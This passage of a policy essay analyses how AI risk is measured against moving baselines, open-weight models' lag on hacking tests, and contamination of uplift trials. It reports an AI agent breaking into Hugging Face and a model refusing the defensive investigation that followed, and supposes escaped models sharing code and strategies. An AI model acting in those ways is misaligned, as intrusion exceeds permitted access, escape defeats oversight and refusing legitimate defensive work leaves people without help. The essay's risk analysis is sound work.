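Williams and colleagues distinguish this gradual erosion, which they compare to a frog in slowly heating water, from a sudden "race to the bottom". Suppose again that the chance of catastrophe is 1% and that every company guards its models well. One careless developer then publishes an unguarded model, and the chance jumps to 3%. Another company has a model that, if released without filters before this, would have raised the chance from 1% to 2.5%. Attackers now have a better model, so the company can say that releasing its own without filters adds almost no risk. Competitors who drop their filters can say the same.

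In the sudden case, outsiders can see the event and a regulator can hold a developer responsible. Gradual erosion may happen without any company being careless or anyone breaking a rule. Williams and colleagues expect a public backlash to be slower when risk rises gradually. A cap on cumulative increases would cover gradual increases, but would not restrain a developer that ignored it.

AI companies' written safety commitments may be weakening. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 instances of commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions of companies' safety frameworks, and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The true share could be somewhat lower, because a language model did the first round of coding, no second person coded the changes independently, and Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another.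 A weaker text also doesn't prove that a company has become less careful, or that it was reacting to a competitor.

Google's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to have a fixed baseline. It referred to acceleration "from 2020–2024 rates", with a doubling as its example. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the next version refers only to "historical rates". If those rates come to include years when AI already did much of the research, a model could speed up the work considerably and still look unremarkable.

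Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, trace a similar drift before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. On earlier flights, engineers had seen damage to the booster rockets' seals. Each safe return seemed to confirm that the damage was tolerable, until the people urging delay had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that, because they chose cases that ended in disaster, they cannot show how often drift ends that way.

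### Can anyone estimate the total?

Defenders of marginal risk reply that nobody can estimate total risk well enough to use it. As Williams and colleagues explain, catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. Analysts can often compare two situations, however, without knowing the absolute probability of either. Nuclear engineers can base their estimates of total risk on records of how often components fail, but nobody has a comparable record of pandemics started with a chatbot's help.

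This is true, but it shows only that the increase is easier to measure. Suppose experts agree that AI has raised a risk 2.6-fold, but put the baseline anywhere from 0.01% to 1% a year. The risk is now between 0.026% and 2.6% a year. A government might tolerate the lower figure but not the higher one, and it can't tell from the ratio which it faces. A company that approves a release because the ratio is small is still making an unstated assumption about the total. Analysts who follow *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimate the baseline first, which makes that assumption explicit.

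Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single risk score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is, so a range would be better. Even a rough range could be compared with a stated limit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such a limit might be a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. They scored twelve companies on how well their frameworks defined the risk they would accept, and none reached 25%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

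A cumulative comparison avoids most of the difficulty. Researchers can find that novices now succeed 2.6 times as often as a fixed control group did without knowing the absolute chance of an attack. This still doesn't measure total risk, but it would reveal risk creep.

### Would a fixed limit bind only the careful?

The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed standard could handicap developers who keep to it while others proceed with weaker safeguards. Suppose a careless developer has already raised the chance of catastrophe to 3%, and a careful company's model would raise it to 3.1%. If the careful company has promised to respect a ceiling of 2% and keeps that promise, the public still faces a 3% risk, and the careful company loses customers to the careless one.

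The objection is sound when applied to a voluntary promise by one company. Anthropic relied on similar reasoning when it rewrote its policy in 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause on its own. The Future of Life Institute has urged it to reverse that change. A pause by Anthropic might embarrass its competitors or give a government time to act, but it would not by itself remove the danger those competitors create.

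The objection is much weaker against a limit that applies to everyone, because the careless developer would break it first. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation the US regulator, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The Frontier Model Forum itself doubts that companies could sustain a fixed standard without industry-wide or international rules, but that is a better reason to make such rules than to let the baseline move.

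How hard it would be to reach an agreement depends on the developers' incentives. In a reply below his post, Krueger suggests that if one project carried an enormous risk of human extinction, its own developers would not want to run it. Each developer would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same, which game theorists call a stag hunt. Credible inspections might then be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by going ahead whatever the others do, so an agreement needs penalties. Ordinary commercial releases look more like a prisoner's dilemma, since the company earns the revenue and the public bears most of the risk.

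### The third developer

Krueger argued that marginal risk cannot be tiny when there are only three to ten leading developers. On a naive estimate, each accounts for a third to a tenth of the total risk, and dividing the chance of human extinction by three or even ten would probably not make it acceptable. A commenter replied with a calculation that assumed each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The first to build one determines the outcome, and has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. With *n* developers, the chance of catastrophe is then (1 − 0.2ⁿ) × 0.9.

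| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds about a thirtieth of the total instead of a third. Krueger conceded that his own estimate had been too naive.

This result depends on the 80% figure. If each developer had a 1% chance of building the dangerous system, three of them would create a 2.67% chance of catastrophe, and the third developer would account for 0.88 percentage points, about a third of the total. An extra developer adds little only when catastrophe is already close to certain. But Krueger notes, in the commenter's favour, that developers use similar technology and may fail for the same reason, in which case a third developer would add less even if the risk were low.

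Any of the three developers can also regard itself as the third. If each answers for only 2.88 points, together they answer for 8.64, and no developer answers for the remaining 80-plus points of the danger. Yet all three stopping together would remove the whole 89.28. The commenter acknowledged that the calculation ignores possible coordination, and that adding developers makes it more likely that one of them will break an agreement.

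Even 2.88 points would be an extraordinary risk for one company to impose. It is almost 300 times the chance of death that the UK nuclear industry treats as unacceptable in any year of a plant's operation, though the commenter's figure has no time period.

### Railways and aircraft

A comparative rule can avoid creep. Europe's GAMAB rule for transport requires new systems to be at least as safe as existing ones. In the table of ten releases, it would replace every 1.1 with 1.0 or less. The tenth system could be no more dangerous than the first, and any improvement in safety would become the new minimum. Creep comes from allowing an increase with each release, and sudden erosion comes from using the worst system as the reference.

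Applied literally to AI, GAMAB would block almost any model with greater dangerous capabilities unless better safeguards offset them. Safety engineers have a more flexible principle, "globally at least equivalent", under which they can accept a greater risk in one place if they reduce risk by at least as much elsewhere. This principle would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because few people would accept a higher chance of a pandemic in return for fewer frauds, and there is no agreed scale for comparing the two.

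Incremental changes have also caused trouble in aviation, the industry that Williams and colleagues contrast with AI. When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing chose to modify its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 MAX could qualify as a variant of the existing 737, which spared airlines expensive simulator training for their pilots. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing compensated with software that could push the nose down.

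According to Barkett and colleagues, the software began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing gradually gave it more authority and made it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Faulty sensor data then led to two fatal crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019. Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety analysis that the US regulator was supposed to oversee. The US limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours had already been in place for decades. A limit on total risk gives little protection if a company judges its own changes one at a time and no one independent checks the total.

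### Caps, double reporting and public notice

The easiest remedy is for companies to report two comparisons with every release, one against the models already available and one against a fixed date. For the fifth release in the table, the figures would be 1.1 and 1.6. Chen and Alaga already ask developers to state which baseline they use, and reporting both would stop a company from choosing the more flattering one. This would require an extra control group, and the company would still make the decision.

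The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers commit to safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current level, and share enough about their safeguards for others to compare them. This would prevent a company from becoming the least careful, but not a race to the bottom, because the commitment weakens whenever the industry's level falls.

A cap on the cumulative increase would deal with creep directly. Krueger mentions allowing each developer a certain rate of increase, and adds that he hasn't seen anybody propose it. A rate alone would only slow the process, since 10% a year still compounds to 2.6-fold in ten years. A cap would set a fixed limit, but somebody would have to divide the allowed increase among developers. If five companies divided a 1.5-fold cap equally, each could raise the risk by about 8.4%, and a sixth company would have no allowance. Without a division,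 the first company to release would take the largest share, which would reward haste. An open-weight release would use up its share permanently.

Public notice is the remedy closest to existing law. California requires large developers to publish any materially modified framework, with a justification, within thirty days. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to send updates to the AI Office. Zhu points out that neither requires a company to list what it changed. Under Zhu's strict standard, which requires a company's own account to make clear what changed and in which direction, companies did not identify 64% of material changes. They left 70% of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under a lenient standard, which accepts a vague mention, they did not identify 30% of material changes.

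Zhu proposes a duty to list every change. Anthropic comes close, since it has published a marked-up copy with each revision of its policy since version 2.2. Between versions 3.0 and 3.1, Zhu found five material changes among 61 commitments, and the marked-up copy showed all five. By the strict standard, someone who read only the change log and version history would have missed two of them. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

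Such a list would also make the law harder to evade. California can fine a developer that violates its own framework up to $1 million, according to Stelling and colleagues, but a company that expects to break a commitment can rewrite the commitment first. Notice also has a drawback, because competitors may treat the lowered safeguards as their new baseline. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival it cites would limit that effect. The courts might limit it too. Williams and colleagues argue that a company that once guarded against a danger, and stopped because a competitor had not guarded against it, would struggle to claim that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

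## Whether the same help would be available elsewhere

Comparing a new model with those already on the market makes sense only if people would use the others instead. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states the usual assumption that an open-weight model adds very little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. It also notes that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives, so the assumption usually goes untested.

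In the invented example, perfect filters on the new model (10% success) prevent one success per hundred novices if everyone turns to the open-weight model (9%), and six if everyone falls back on web search (4%). When a share *s* of them turn to the open-weight model and the rest to web search, the result is

successes prevented per hundred = 10 − 9*s* − 4(1 − *s*) = 6 − 5*s*

If half of them switch, the filters prevent 3.5 successes, more than three times the estimate from a post-AI baseline, which implicitly sets *s* to 1.

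### Would people switch?

Williams and colleagues say that a company can lower its safeguards to a rival's level without increasing misuse only if three conditions hold: bad actors must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They call the first two conditions questionable and think the third is unlikely to hold.

People do not always know which model would help them most. Someone might use a famous chatbot that is worse at the task, or never learn that a lesser-known model has a dangerous ability because nobody has published it. For hacking, the most helpful model has become easier to identify, since governments and research groups now publish test results that name the most capable open-weight models. A professional criminal probably reads these results, but a teenager acting on impulse may not.

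*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes a real case of a user switching models after a refusal. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, and Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate the breach. Opus refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so the company used an open-weight model instead. This shows that a refusal can lead a determined user to switch to another model, and that safeguards can obstruct defenders. But few organisations know open-weight models better than Hugging Face does, so the case is weak evidence about a novice working alone.

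According to the same paper, the hardware needed to run a model privately limits most people to small models, which are typically weaker than the leading closed ones. A user can avoid this limit by renting access to a large open-weight model online, although the host may then see the requests. Price is rarely the obstacle. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight.

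Those prices leave out the user's own work. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that open weights replace a provider's fees with the costs of computing, engineering, maintenance and checking. A cheap model that reports many false security flaws can cost more overall, because somebody has to check each one. Expertise matters too. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) doubts that restricting particular models achieves much, but it considers the objection that an attacker without expertise might get nowhere after losing access to a leading model. The objection is based on the paper's own results. Its system found nine out of nine targets with assistance that experts had spent months designing, but none when working autonomously.

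The share who switch is therefore probably close to 1 among organised gangs and much lower among amateurs. The same filter could stop most amateurs but almost no gangs.

### Using two models together

The formula assumes that each novice uses only one model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people can misuse combinations of models even when each model is safe by itself.

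If novices in the invented example succeeded 14% of the time using both models together, keeping them away from the new one would prevent five successes per hundred, even if all of them already had the open-weight model. A study that tested the models separately would compare 10% for the new model with 9% for the open-weight one and report a gain of one percentage point. Two models with the same overall score can be good at different things, so having both can help more than having either alone. A company that wants to rely on substitution would therefore have to give one group the open-weight model and another group both models.

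### Accidents and loss of control

An attacker looks for the model with the weakest safeguards, but someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine or confides in it during a mental health crisis does not. Williams and colleagues expect harms such as bad health advice and help with suicide attempts to grow with the number of people exposed to a risky model.

A company with 50 million users might have safeguards that keep serious accidents to one per million users a year, while a careless rival has ten per million. If the company copied the rival's standards, accidents among its own users would rise from 50 a year to 500. The availability of the rival's model wouldn't offset this increase, because most of these users would never have used it. Only those who would otherwise have gone to the rival would face the same danger either way. Williams and colleagues think that structural risks, which come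 from the way models change the institutions and incentives around them, might also grow with each careless deployment.

Loss of control doesn't depend on a user seeking help, so each model that might escape adds another chance of failure, like the second careless laboratory in Krueger's example. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might also amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, which would make two of them more than twice as dangerous as one. If a company cites a rival's weak safeguards to justify its own, its argument therefore applies, at best, to deliberate misuse.

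### How far behind open-weight models are

If no open-weight model is equally capable yet, whether people could get the same help elsewhere depends on how soon one will arrive. AISI estimates this delay for hacking by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one, then counting the months between their releases.

AISI uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, covering skills such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The second is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish. On one range, which has 32 steps and which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model less than seven months older. Together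 these results give a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and a model may stall because of poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger defences. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that, in AISI's tests on a small company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Neither completed the hardest range, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved in every run they finished. AISI concluded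 that the gap had broadly held, at about four and a half months. Ten attempts are too few to establish a precise match, though, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single cybersecurity index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses this index to compare open-weight and closed models. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

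Gaps in general ability between open and closed models tend to be smaller. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months on Epoch AI's general index since January 2026, more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that individual models varied widely.

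| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 4.5 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | Average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days |

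AISI and Epoch AI disagree less than they appear to in the table, because they count differently. AISI counts from the closed model's release to the open model's. Epoch AI counted back from October 2026, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for more than a month, so its estimate would be shorter by AISI's method. Raschka gives both kinds of figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, although the model hadn't changed. The gap between releases is the better guide to how long it takes for a closed model's abilities to become freely available.

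### Why a gap in scores is not a gap in help

A general score can hide a large weakness. Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, was 95 days behind at release on Raschka's measure. But in a July 2026 evaluation published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it failed all 41 tasks that required writing code to hijack a target computer, while the most capable models succeeded in an average of 20. On AISI's 32-step range, it completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). An analyst who relied on the general score would have thought that attackers had nearly caught up.

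Developers can also weaken a model selectively. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may be one reason the model was further behind on hacking than on general ability. It still had enough hacking ability to match Mythos 5. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests, so a biosecurity official cannot learn from its estimates how soon open-weight models will match closed ones in helping with pathogens.

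The testers switch off the closed models' safeguards to measure the most those models can do. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that the comparison is therefore not with closed models as companies ordinarily serve them. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, but Mythos 5 might refuse requests when its safeguards are on. An open-weight model can therefore give an attacker more usable help than any closed model on the day its weights are released, even if it is months behind in ability.

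Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case open-weight models are further behind than they look. AISI, on the other hand, thinks it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

Equal scores also do not mean equal damage. AISI's ranges had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) gives another example, in which Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it with the Firefox browser. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the page before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw.

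### Counting months of earlier access

Because of the lag, analysts can treat a new model as bringing harm forward, a middle position between treating its help as already available and blaming it for all the harm that follows. Lambert took this position when he argued that accidentally publishing Claude Mythos Preview's weights in April 2026 would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable, came out a few months later, and he saw little public evidence of great harm in its first month. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, he largely stood by the argument but admitted it made him nervous and doubted that "fine" had been the right word. Epoch AI's index also placed GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview, so its release was a weaker test of his argument than he thought.

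Some invented numbers show how the method works. Suppose 1,000 people a month attempt a harmful task, and publishing a model's weights would raise their success rate from 9% to 15%. That is 60 extra successes a month, or 3,600 over five years. But if another developer will publish an equally capable model in six months regardless, the world with the early release differs from the world without it only until then:

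added harm = extra harm per month × months until equal help would have been free anyway

The early release adds 60 × 6 = 360 successes, a tenth of the five-year figure. A company that points out that similar models are coming might wrongly imply that the release adds none.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) develops this idea mathematically. Each group of people has its own waiting time for an adequate substitute. A group could get one by building a model, stealing one, buying access through an intermediary or waiting for a rival's release. If the chance of getting a substitute is the same at every moment, the share still waiting after time *t* is e^(−λ*t*), where 1/λ is the average wait. At that point, a release at the start benefits only those who would otherwise still be waiting.

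In Commey's illustration, well-resourced attackers wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute, and ordinary defenders wait 1.43. After a year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have none, so withholding the model would have held back a larger share of the defenders. Commey assumed these waits rather than measuring them, and stresses that the defenders' longer wait does not by itself justify a release. Opportunistic attackers would also get nearly the full benefit of an early release, because they would have almost no other source of help. That seems too pessimistic if strong models become free within months, unless these attackers cannot find or run them.

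An adequate substitute must also suit the task. A model that is good at finding software flaws may not replace one that can carry out an entire break-in. The release date of the next comparable model is therefore only the earliest date on which the same help might be available elsewhere.

### What breaks the calculation

The calculation assumes that the early release does not affect when the next model arrives, but it may well do so. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable, a technique called distillation. The article suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and poorly on hacking. If the accusation is true, the lag is short partly because Anthropic released Fable. A developer that needs six months with a leading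 model to learn from might need twelve without one, and the early release would then add 720 successes instead of 360.

Forecasts of the lag can also be circular. If several developers each publish a model because they expect the others to do so within six months, their forecasts may come true only because they all reason alike. Each release then appears in the calculation as a small acceleration, even though the releases together produce risk creep.

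The most serious problem is that nobody can recall open weights. If a government restricts open-weight models four months after the release, or the other developer decides that its own model is too dangerous to publish, the equal model never arrives but copies of the early one remain. If the chance of this is one in five, the expected number of extra successes over five years is 0.8 × 360 + 0.2 × 3,600 = 1,008, of which 720 come from the unlikely case. With a closed model, the company could notice misuse after two months and add filters, which would limit the total to 120 if they worked.

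| What happens | Months added | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model gets effective filters after two months | 2 | 120 |
| An equal open-weight model arrives in six months regardless | 6 | 360 |
| It would have taken twelve months without the early release | 12 | 720 |
| One-in-five chance that it never arrives | 16.8 on average | 1,008 |
| It certainly never arrives | 60 | 3,600 |

The method also treats every month as equally dangerous. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. If defenders repair the worst flaws in those six months, an early release exposes people when they are most vulnerable. If defenders do nothing, withholding the model may only postpone the damage, because attackers could find the same flaws six months later.

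In Commey's model, a head start is useful only if the chosen defenders finish installing their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If, on average, installation takes six months and attackers need 1.05 years to find a substitute (the figure in Commey's illustration), a six-month head start gives the defenders about a 52% chance of finishing in time.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

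The most useful evidence would be records of which models offenders used, whether another model had refused them first, and what they did next. Companies with closed models can see refused requests and banned accounts, but not where those users go. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that nobody can centrally monitor open-weight models, and that their spread and effects are difficult to track. Developers therefore can't see when a refused or banned user switches to an open-weight model. Investigators might find evidence of the switch on a suspect's seized computer, but only for people who had been caught.

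Researchers could also set one chatbot to refuse a harmless task, leave participants free to use other models, and count how many rephrase the request, switch models or give up. Rephrasing can make switching unnecessary, and most participants in Zhang's trial reported little trouble with the models' safeguards. Volunteers would still differ from criminals, who may be more persistent and more worried about leaving a trace.

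Comparing the number of attacks before and after an open-weight release would be less informative, because closed models, defences and the number of people looking for flaws change at the same time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls estimates of how a deployed system changes risk complex and dependent on context. But even a rough estimate of the switching rate would help. In the invented example, filters on the new model prevent 1.25 successes per hundred if 95% of refused novices move to the open-weight model, and 4.5 if 30% do.

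## Whether a control group can still be kept free of AI

A company that measures danger against a pre-AI baseline needs people who will attempt the task without AI. In 2026 researchers can still keep novices away from chatbots in supervised lab sessions. They have much more trouble with professionals, many of whom no longer want to work without AI, and they can hardly find anyone AI has never influenced. Researchers usually approximate 2021 conditions by using today's internet with AI switched off, but this too depends on keeping AI off throughout the study.

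### How AI gets into a control arm

A participant in the control group may break the rules and ask a chatbot at home, which researchers call *contamination*. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines based on practice in medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering, treats contamination as a threat to a trial's *internal validity*, meaning whether the AI caused the difference between the arms. The guidelines also list related threats: teammates or classmates who pass on what a chatbot told them, a model that changes during the study, and one arm following the rules on AI use more faithfully than the other. Researchers can monitor compliance, keep to one version of each model, and assign whole teams or classes to the same arm when participants are likely to share what they learn.

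A participant can also use AI without breaking any rule. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so Active Site's firewall blocked these answers as well as chatbots. AI-written web pages are harder to block, because a page's address doesn't show whether AI wrote it. Both arms have access to the same pages, so a trial can still measure what a chatbot adds to the present internet. But the controls no longer have the internet of 2021, and they could do better or worse than they would have then, depending on whether the AI-written pages teach or mislead them.

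Researchers cannot remove what participants learned from AI before a trial. A student who has spent two years asking a chatbot about coursework may know more biology than a similar student in 2021, which would make uplift look smaller than it should. *Cyborg evals*, an essay about measuring how long software tasks take, argues that the bias can also run the other way, because an engineer who gives up AI today would be significantly slower than one who worked before language models. In its hypothetical example, a task that took eight hours in 2024 now takes 20 without AI. An engineer who finishes it in four hours with AI is five times as fast as today's engineers without it, but only twice as fast as those of 2024. This argument matters less for novices, who had no skill to lose.

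The *STREAM (ChemBio)* reporting standard offers limited help here, because it was written for benchmark tests and has only preliminary guidance, in an appendix, for trials with human participants. It also quotes a definition of uplift studies that compares AI with "status quo tools (e.g. internet search)". For many people a chatbot is now a status quo tool, so a trial that gives its control group status quo tools could get a different result from one that allows only internet search.

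### The arithmetic of contamination

Suppose 60% of participants succeed with AI and 40% without it, a true difference of 20 percentage points. If 30% of the controls secretly use AI and get its full benefit, they succeed 60% of the time, and the control arm as a whole succeeds 46% of the time (0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 60). The trial reports a difference of 14 points. When a share *c* of the controls get the full benefit,

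apparent difference = true difference × (1 − *c*)

The number of participants a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference it has to detect. If a share *c* of the control group uses AI despite the rules, the trial needs about 1/(1 − *c*)² times as many people. For example, a trial might need 95 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level if no controls use AI. It would need 196 in each arm if 30% of them do.

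| Controls who get the full benefit of AI | A true 20 points appears as | Participants needed, compared with a clean trial |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 points | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 18 points | 1.2 times |
| 30% | 14 points | 2.0 times |
| 50% | 10 points | 4 times |
| 70% | 6 points | 11 times |

The formula assumes that everyone in the AI arm uses AI, that controls who break the rules benefit from it as much as the AI arm does, and that it would have helped the other controls by the same amount. The last column also assumes that contamination doesn't change the variability of the results, which is roughly true when success rates are near 50%. If the true rates were 10% and 30%, the same contamination would raise the required sample from 59 to 138 people per arm, a factor of 2.3.

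Someone in the control group who consults a chatbot once a week gets only part of the benefit. If 30% of controls use AI and get half the benefit, a true difference of 20 points shrinks to 17, as it would if 15% got the full benefit. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, four controls admitted to using AI. Even if they had got the full benefit, they would have reduced a difference of 20 points only to about 19. Some participants may have hidden their use, but contamination of this kind shrinks a difference without reversing it, so it cannot explain why slightly more controls than AI users completed the core tasks.

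Researchers who know the value of *c* can correct their estimate by dividing by 1 − *c*, which turns the 14 points back into 20. The margin of error grows by the same factor, so the correction doesn't restore the lost precision. Leaving out the controls who broke the rule can move the estimate further from the truth. Suppose the struggling controls are the ones who use AI. Without it, they would have succeeded 19% of the time and the rest of the arm 49%, which still averages 40%. Leaving them out raises the control arm's success rate to 49% and reduces the measured difference to 11 points, which is further from the true 20 than the uncorrected 14.

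The 2026 guidelines would require still larger trials, because they set the significance level for novel causal claims at 0.005, a tenth of the usual 0.05. The trial that needed 95 people per arm would then need 160, or 332 with 30% contamination. None of the uplift trials described so far had 100 people in an arm.

### When people refuse to work without AI

The research organisation METR has the best evidence of what happens when a study asks professionals to give up AI. In early 2025 it asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer). In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks.

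In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why METR no longer trusts this method. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. But a larger share of developers than before did not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. METR believes it systematically missed the people who expected the most from AI.

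Developers' reluctance to work without AI also biased which tasks they submitted and finished. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of those.

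A hypothetical example shows how much withholding tasks could distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. The average saving is 25%. If the developer withholds the three tasks that AI speeds up most, the measured saving falls to 10%. METR's survey figure is a share of developers, so it doesn't measure the share of tasks withheld.

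METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helps these developers. That is plausible, but it depends on developers knowing which tasks AI will speed up, and METR's first study had shown that developers' estimates can be quite unreliable. If they guessed badly, the tasks they withheld resembled the others and the bias was small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how far the speed-up has grown since early 2025.

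A trial with novices avoids part of this problem because the researchers choose the tasks, so participants cannot hold any back. People who would rather not go two months without a chatbot can still decline to apply, or drop out once they learn which arm they are in. Counting the dropouts in each arm would show part of this loss, but not how many people never applied.

METR has considered shorter and better-paid experiments, which might persuade more people to accept working without AI. It has also considered having each developer work either with AI on every task or without it on every task. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but METR expects that even more of them would refuse to join and that the experiment would be worse at detecting an effect. Other options are surveys and records of ordinary work, which don't need a group working without AI but are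 weaker evidence of cause. The essay *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes four kinds of experiment on people working with AI. The first compares people working alone with people using the latest model, so it would still require the volunteers METR struggled to find.

### Firewalls, archives and old control arms

A blocked network is the most practical way to keep AI out when participants work on site with equipment the researchers control, as in laboratory trials with novices. It is much less useful in studies of professionals who work on their own projects from home.

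A stored copy of the web from 2021 would match the wording of OpenAI's threshold better than any live search engine, because it would have no AI answers and very few AI-written pages. Researchers would have to give both arms the copy, or the difference between them would include the effect of five years of new web pages as well as the AI. The copy would also have to include YouTube, which the Active Site participants valued most, because a text-only archive would weaken the control group and exaggerate uplift. Even a complete archive would not change what participants already know.

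Researchers could also reuse an old control arm. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, also published by METR (2026), recommends running trials like Active Site's every six months, separately from companies' release schedules. It says Active Site's trial helped establish how well novices do, which had been a major point of disagreement. That will make it easier for officials to judge what an uplift of, say, 15 points in a later trial means.

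But the old arm is a weak substitute for a new one. Its five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 15%. Volunteers in 2027 may also differ from those in 2025 in ways unrelated to the model, and random assignment doesn't protect against this when the two arms are years apart.

### Two effects that trials confuse

Researchers can remove some of the difficulty by deciding which effect they want to measure. In the invented example, the new model's effect is six percentage points compared with no AI (10% against 4%). Compared with what people use now, it is one point (10% against 9%) if they all use the open-weight model.

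Now suppose researchers tell the controls to use web search but don't check, and 30% of them use the open-weight model. The control arm succeeds 5.5% of the time, and the measured effect is 4.5 points. That understates the effect of AI and greatly overstates the effect of the new model. If more controls broke the rules in a later trial, the figure would fall further, even if neither model had changed.

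| What the control arm has | What the trial measures |
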